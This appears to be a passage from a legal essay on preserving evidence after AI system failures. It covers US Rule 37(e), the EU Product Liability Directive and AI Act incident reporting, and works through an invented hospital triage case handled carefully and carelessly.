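The rule encourages a developer to repair a system quickly, which benefits later users, but gives the developer no reason to keep the old version. It may also discourage a thorough investigation, because federal courts have often refused to extend the protection to tests and reports that explain what went wrong. A cautious lawyer might then advise the company to fix the fault and write down as little as possible about it. Partial protection for honest safety analysis would reduce that temptation, but it could also keep the most useful document in the case from an injured person.

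### When electronic evidence is missing

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic records for a current or expected lawsuit but lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the records cannot be restored or replaced.

The consequences depend mainly on intent. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear how the record disappeared. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the record was unfavourable, or may decide the case against the party that lost it, only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

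Some courts used to allow that instruction when a party had only been negligent. The current version of the rule ended this in 2015, partly because companies were keeping enormous amounts of data for fear of being sanctioned. Keeping so much data also harms users, as the order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations showed.

Few of the losses in the earlier cases would lead to a severe penalty under this rule. Specialists recovered the Benavides snapshot from the wrecked Tesla, so it was not permanently lost. When OpenAI erased its agents' messages on 6 July 2026, it was repairing an outage and probably did not expect a lawsuit. The rule also doesn't cover information that a company never recorded.

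Rule 37(e) therefore encourages a developer to suspend automatic deletion as soon as someone is badly hurt, and to record what it did to preserve the evidence. A developer that is merely careless has little to fear from the rule. The harshest penalties require intent, which is very hard to prove when an update overwrites a file automatically and the developer usually has the best evidence of why that happened. That requirement is still fair, because a lost log file shouldn't decide a case that the developer might deserve to win. But judges should use the milder measures generously when a company designed its system to erase crash records.

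### The EU's new rules on product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts more pressure on developers to produce evidence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Products released before then remain under the 1985 directive. Member states must write the new rules into national law, so details may vary.

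An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving this is difficult when the manufacturer has all the records, so once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a claimant who still finds it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage after disclosure need only show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

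Under Rule 37(e), an American plaintiff usually has to prove bad intent before a jury may assume that a missing file would have hurt the defendant's case. The directive instead puts the risk on the company. If it withholds the file, it can lose on the question of defect regardless of its intent.

However, the directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence only if the company has it at its disposal, so a company that has overwritten the failed version may argue that it has nothing to disclose. Judges should not accept this argument from a company that destroyed the version after learning of the injury. Otherwise, a company that destroys evidence would be better off than one that keeps it and refuses to hand it over.

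The directive also changes a developer's responsibility for updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The ability to send updates counts as control. For most products, giving up that ability to avoid this liability would be a mistake, because the developer would still be liable for faults that existed from the start and could no longer fix them.

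The European directive has no general equivalent of Rule 407. Courts deciding whether a product was defective consider recalls and similar steps, but neither a recall nor the existence of a better version creates a presumption of a defect by itself. This protects companies slightly less than the American rule does, but it probably won't deter many repairs, because leaving a known danger in place exposes a company to far larger claims.

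An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and liability normally lasts ten years from when the product went on the market. A developer that deletes its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months may be unable to defend itself against a later claim. After a serious incident, it should keep the failed version and the relevant logs until those periods have passed.

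### A death in an emergency department

An invented example shows how these rules apply together. In September 2028, a hospital uses an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The system first went on sale that August, so the AI Act applies in full. The developer hosts the system for this hospital and 40 others, and sends out an update on a Friday. Early the following Monday, a man with chest pain dies in the waiting room after the system rates him as not urgent.

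| Time | What the hospital and the developer do |
|---|---|
| Monday, 06:40 | A senior nurse notices the rating and suspects the system. Staff go back to ranking patients themselves, reassess everyone in the waiting room, and call the developer. |
| 07:00 | The developer stops automatic deletion and all planned updates. It begins phoning the other hospitals, and switches off the ratings at each one as soon as nurses there have taken over. |
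| 07:20 | Engineers copy the software version, the model's weights, the settings and the logs since Friday, along with the man's data and the system's raw output. They record a checksum for each file and give the hospital a copy of its own records. |
| 08:15 | The developer sends the authority an initial report. It describes the death, the suspected link and the copies, and mentions that a repair will follow. |
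| 08:30 | Working on a second copy, engineers find that Friday's update treats a missing blood pressure reading as normal. The man's reading was missing. |
| 13:00 | They finish a patch and test it on his case and several thousand earlier ones. |
| 15:30 | The developer tells the authority exactly what it will change and when. |
| 15:45 | With the hospital's agreement, it installs the patch there. Nurses keep making their own rankings as a check. |
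| Tuesday and Wednesday | The other hospitals accept the patch and switch the ratings back on. |
| Following Tuesday | The developer completes its report on the eighth day after the death, two days before the limit. |

The authority never approves the patch, but it knows about the patch beforehand and can object. If the authority asks a question, the developer is expected to answer within 24 hours under the Commission's draft.

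Copying the system doesn't delay anyone's protection, because the nurses have already taken over. But ranking patients by hand for nine hours is slower, and some people will wait longer than they should. If a train crash had filled the department that morning, the developer could have saved the faulty version, sent the authority two sentences and rolled back to the version from before Friday. Rolling back also alters the system, but it is much quicker than a new patch.

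The copied logs contain the medical details of people unconnected with the death. The developer should limit the copies to the period since Friday's update and restrict who may open them.

Triage software may also count as a medical device. In that case, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights, and the developer reports the death under the Medical Device Regulation. The report goes to a different recipient, but that regulation also allows at most ten days after a death.

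### The same morning, done wrongly

Suppose instead that the engineer who takes the call at 06:40 recognises the fault within half an hour. By 07:30 she has sent a corrected version to all 41 hospitals. It overwrites Friday's version, and restarting the service clears the detailed record of how the system reached each rating.

Corrected ratings are available eight hours earlier than in the careful version of events. But the untested patch rates every patient with a missing reading as critical, which pushes patients who really are critical further down the queue. Nobody has phoned the other hospitals, so their staff don't reassess the patients the system rated over the weekend, some of whom are still waiting.

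The company's managers call the patch a bug fix and decide to finish their own review before reporting anything. On the ninth day the reviewers blame the nurse who left the blood pressure field empty. The managers can't test this explanation, because the version of the system that rated the man no longer exists. They report the death on the fourteenth day, believing they have fifteen.

The report is four days late. On the Commission's reading, the company has also broken paragraph 6 by altering the system before informing anyone. The authority can fine the company but can't recover the old version.

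If the man's family sues, the court can order the company to disclose how the system reached its rating, but the company will reply that it no longer has that record. The family can still argue that rating a man with chest pain as not urgent was an obvious malfunction, or that the missing evidence makes their case excessively difficult to prove. In an American court, they would have to rely on Rule 37(e). The judge could let the jury hear about the loss but couldn't tell it to assume the record was unfavorable to the company, because an engineer hurrying to protect patients almost certainly didn't intend to deprive the family of evidence.

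Losing the old version and its records could also hurt the developer. If the man's blood pressure reached the system and a fault in the hospital's network delayed his rating, that evidence could have cleared the developer.
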